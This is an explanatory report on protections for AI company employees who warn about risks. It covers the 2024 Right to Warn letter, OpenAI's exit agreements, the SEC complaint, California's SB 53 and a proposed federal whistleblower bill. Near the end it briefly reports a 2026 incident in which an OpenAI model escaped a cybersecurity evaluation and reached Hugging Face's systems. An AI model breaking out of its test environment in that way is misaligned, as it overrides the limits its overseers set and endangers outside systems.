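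Legislation could do more than a court, which could at best have ruled on which of former OpenAI employees' existing contracts were valid. A new law could also protect current employees at every company it covered, and it could protect warnings about dangers that were still legal.

In this interview Lessig spoke mainly as the group's lawyer. The wage argument was a legal position that served his clients, so he had good reason to state it more confidently than a neutral scholar would. He also seems to have shared their aims. He said he had been "keen to help them" because of the potential threat from AI.

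### Whether companies can police themselves

By November 2024, Lessig was arguing for regulation of AI companies as well as for his clients' freedom to speak. He told Bloomberg Tax that people should be thinking about "the 100 ways in which these companies can lose control of these technologies". He called it naïve to think that AI companies could police themselves and concluded, "We need regulation." Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarised this as a call for more direct government regulation.

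This is best read as Lessig's own opinion, because Bloomberg Tax said he had "represented" OpenAI employees, in the past tense, and he was no longer discussing their contracts. He had also supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. His clients did not necessarily agree with him, although at least Kokotajlo held a similar view. Kokotajlo had told Roose in June that AI needed a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" instead of a few private companies racing in secret.

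This view is in some tension with the letter, which asked companies to make voluntary commitments. If companies cannot be trusted to manage the risks, it is not obvious why they would keep a promise to let employees expose them. The best answer is that the promises were a stopgap. A company that broke a public promise not to punish critics would at least embarrass itself, as OpenAI had found in May. But embarrassment works best when the offence is easy to understand and easy to correct. OpenAI could easily drop its threat to former employees' equity. Delaying a major model for months of further testing would be far more expensive, and outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether the delay was warranted.

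The regulation Lessig called for also bears on his earlier point about illegality, because each safety rule would bring more warnings under ordinary whistleblower law. If a law required companies to test their models and report the results honestly, an employee who exposed a hidden test would be reporting a violation, and in California section 1102.5 would already protect that report. Some warnings would still fall outside whistleblower law, because legislators cannot write rules for dangers that nobody has yet noticed, and employees may be the first to notice them.

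Newsom considered SB 1047 too stringent, and critics including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said it could hurt California's lead in AI. These objections to the burden of safety rules apply less to protections for employees who speak up. A whistleblower law does not tell a company how to build a model, though it does make it harder to keep the model's problems private.

In July 2025 Lessig was still trying to change company policy. He backed a campaign, announced in AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), to open those policies to public review. This fits with his distrust of self-policing, since an employee cannot judge a company's promise of protection without seeing its terms.

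## What has changed for AI employees who want to warn the public?

People who leave AI companies can criticise them more safely than they could in early 2024, and since January 2026 California has protected some employees who report catastrophic dangers to officials. But neither California's law nor the main federal bill protects someone who takes confidential information to the press, a protection that was the signatories' most demanding request.

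### The complaint to the SEC

Anonymous whistleblowers challenged OpenAI's contracts next, writing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, on 1 July 2024 about a formal complaint they had recently filed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. There is no evidence that Lessig filed the complaint or that any of the 13 signatories was behind it.

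SEC rules forbid companies to use agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers could therefore attack the wording of OpenAI's contracts without proving that any model was dangerous. Senator Warren's office (2024) published a letter to Altman that quotes their four allegations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
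- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowing.

The waiver could have cost employees a lot of money. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to about 444 whistleblowers since 2012, or roughly $5 million each on average.

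Even a complete victory at the SEC would have protected only reports to regulators, not warnings to the public. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed any direct action by the agency.

The complaint helped get some answers from OpenAI. Five senators wrote to Altman about it and about the restrictive agreements, and Jason Kwon replied on 31 July. He said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees, which sounds broader than the promise in May, which made an exception for mutual clauses. He also said that the employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Warren's office then asked in a letter whether the handbook or the employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted, how many reports the company's hotline had received, and how many had reached the board.

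### Saunders's testimony and the Musk brief

William Saunders testified before the US Senate in September 2024. According to AIWI's summary, he warned that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe, and that employees urgently needed better whistleblower protection. He also gave the kind of detail that Newton had found lacking in June, testifying that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

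In April 2025, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing Altman and the company for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. That month, Lessig asked the court to let twelve former OpenAI employees submit an amicus brief, in which outsiders offer a court their arguments. The twelve included every former OpenAI employee who had signed the 2024 letter by name, except Daniel Ziegler.

The twelve argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them to it. In a declaration that Goldman quotes, one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements in the exit papers. Markov reasoned that Altman was probably misleading staff about other things, including the company's charter. He was inferring this from his view of Altman's character, and the leaked documents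 had shown only that Altman signed papers containing the terms. Markov worked for a competitor, Anthropic, though much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he stood to lose money if Musk won.

The brief would enter the court record only if Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. It is unclear whether she did, or whether the brief affected the case.

Less than two weeks later, Lessig and more than 30 others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring, which needed both officials' approval. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counts nine former employees among the signers, five of whom had also joined the brief. In May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees may have helped bring this about, but a coalition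 of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups was also pressing California's attorney general at the time.

### How far companies meet the four principles

Companies have moved furthest on the first principle, which opposed agreements that forbid criticism. OpenAI has dropped such clauses from its standard exit papers. CNBC reported in June 2024 that former employees would have the same limits as current employees in the company's share sales.

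Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The scandal over OpenAI's exit papers in May may have prompted Anthropic's decision, but the signatories' letter cannot have, because they published it on 4 June.

The AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, rates companies on whether they have said that such agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition, according to AIWI, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. These scores measure what companies have disclosed, not whether they silence their staff or how they would treat an employee who embarrassed them.

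Progress on the second principle, an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, is only partial. OpenAI has its hotline and a Raising Concerns Policy, which AIWI dates to April 2024 in one passage and October 2024 in another. October seems to be the publication date, because the policy appeared on OpenAI's website that month, with a note that the company "has long had" it. Senators had been asking about OpenAI's whistleblower rules for months by then, and their questions are a likelier immediate cause of the publication than the June letter.

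OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026. It was then the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, while Anthropic had shared some details and promised to publish the rest. But AIWI found it unclear whether the people handling reports at OpenAI were separate from its lawyers, human resources staff and executives, which would matter to an employee with a complaint about an executive.

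No company appears to have accepted the third principle as Saunders explained it, which would let employees share confidential information with the public as long as it is not a trade secret. OpenAI's policy recognises a right to report to government agencies, which is useful, but an agency can keep a report from the public.

The fourth principle was that companies should not retaliate against people who go public when other processes have failed. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns in the ways its policy describes, but AIWI warns that this promise may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

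Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company has kept such a promise. Tech Policy Press describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish whose account is true.

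### California's law

California's legislature first tried to go beyond voluntary promises with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have protected employees who told state officials that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Lessig backed it in a public letter that August with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the three researchers who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Kokotajlo and Saunders also publicly supported it after OpenAI opposed it.

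Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to AIWI, SB 53 builds on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened, whose report refers to the signatories' demands. But SB 1047 had already contained whistleblower protections, so the letter was at most one influence among several.

SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53's safety rules.

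In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. The enacted statute covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to see the tester's results may not.

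Employees can make a protected report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to the press. The statute voids confidentiality agreements only where they block reports to those recipients. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the protection when it says the law prevents these agreements from barring employees from speaking publicly.

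The same lawyers complain that SB 53 does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover money for lost earnings or emotional distress, but AIWI praises the law for shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Such a rule would help in a case like the fired OpenAI executive's, but child-safety concerns would probably fall below the catastrophic threshold.

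SB 53 advances the second principle by requiring the largest frontier companies to set up internal channels for anonymous reports, but it does not require an independent organisation to receive them.

Its future is also uncertain. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI regulation. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a federal draft that would override state laws on AI model development, including California's, for three years. The draft appears to be Representative Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has its own whistleblower protections.

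### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. Senator Coons's office said the bill was a response to the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Bullock and Arnold also trace the bill to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers. Both accounts attribute the bill more to the contracts that Kokotajlo refused to sign than to the letter that followed.

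The text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Grassley's office covers reports of lawbreaking and reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Lessig and the signatories had complained that existing protections left out the second kind of report. The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a company's models.

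The test comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have not required a catastrophe to satisfy it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the potential harm was. The government had fired Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, after she told The Washington Post that understaffing had made parks and a parkway less safe. She eventually won her job back.

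An AI employee who did the same would not have her protection. The bill covers reports to government officials and inside the company. Bullock and Arnold say it would probably exclude disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, as well as fears about highly speculative future harms. An employee worried that AI might eventually cause human extinction, the gravest risk in the signatories' letter, would therefore need to point to a more immediate danger to be protected.

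Within those limits, the bill is stronger than SB 53. Employees could not sign away their rights in a contract, so a confidentiality agreement could not stop a protected report. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain first to the Department of Labor and could move the case to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employees who won could get their jobs back, along with double back pay and legal fees.

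But Congress has not passed it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists one action on the bill, its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tech Policy Press considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which meant senators could still take it up later.

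The Senate seems to have moved slowly. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the defence bill that the full House had passed with a Senate committee's version. There is no evidence that Congress has since adopted the whistleblower amendment, so in December 2026 the federal protection remains a proposal.

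### What the engineer could do now

The engineer in the earlier example, whose company published seven reassuring cyberattack test results and withheld three alarming ones, had little protection in 2024 even if she went to the government. Whether she has more today depends on how bad the three withheld results are.

Suppose they show that the model could help someone carry out an attack costing $50 million. That is a twentieth of SB 53's damage threshold, so she could not claim to be reporting a catastrophic risk unless the attack would also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The statute also counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a human with the model's help might not count, however much damage it did.

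Now suppose the tests show that the model could carry out a $2 billion attack by itself. The engineer's job is to assess such risks, so SB 53 would protect her if she told the attorney general. The selective report might also be illegal, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In that case, California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, could also protect colleagues who reported it, even if they didn't work on safety.

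The federal bill would help her in the $50 million case as well. The danger is specific, the company is about to release the model, and it has hidden the results instead of dealing with them. She could report all three to a federal agency despite her confidentiality agreement. If the company fired her, she would have a good claim.

Tech Policy Press applies the same test to a real incident from 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and told the government, but the federal bill probably would have.

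None of this protects the engineer if she calls a reporter. The fourth principle would have let her go public if the attorney general received her report and did nothing, but SB 53 and the federal bill would not protect her even then.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Two public departures in autumn 2026 suggest it has become easier to leave an AI company and criticise it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, and his parting warning about existential risk went viral. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

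Neither case shows much about people who stay at their companies. Coxon and Robinson had given up their jobs, and an overall judgment about a company's culture or the dangers of AI need not reveal anything confidential. They used the same freedom to speak after leaving that Kokotajlo had risked his equity to keep in 2024. A current employee who wanted to publish a failed safety test would face most of the same risks as the letter's anonymous signatories.

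Coxon's warning did get a response. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down. Sources told the news site Semafor that the resignation was also a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But that same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.
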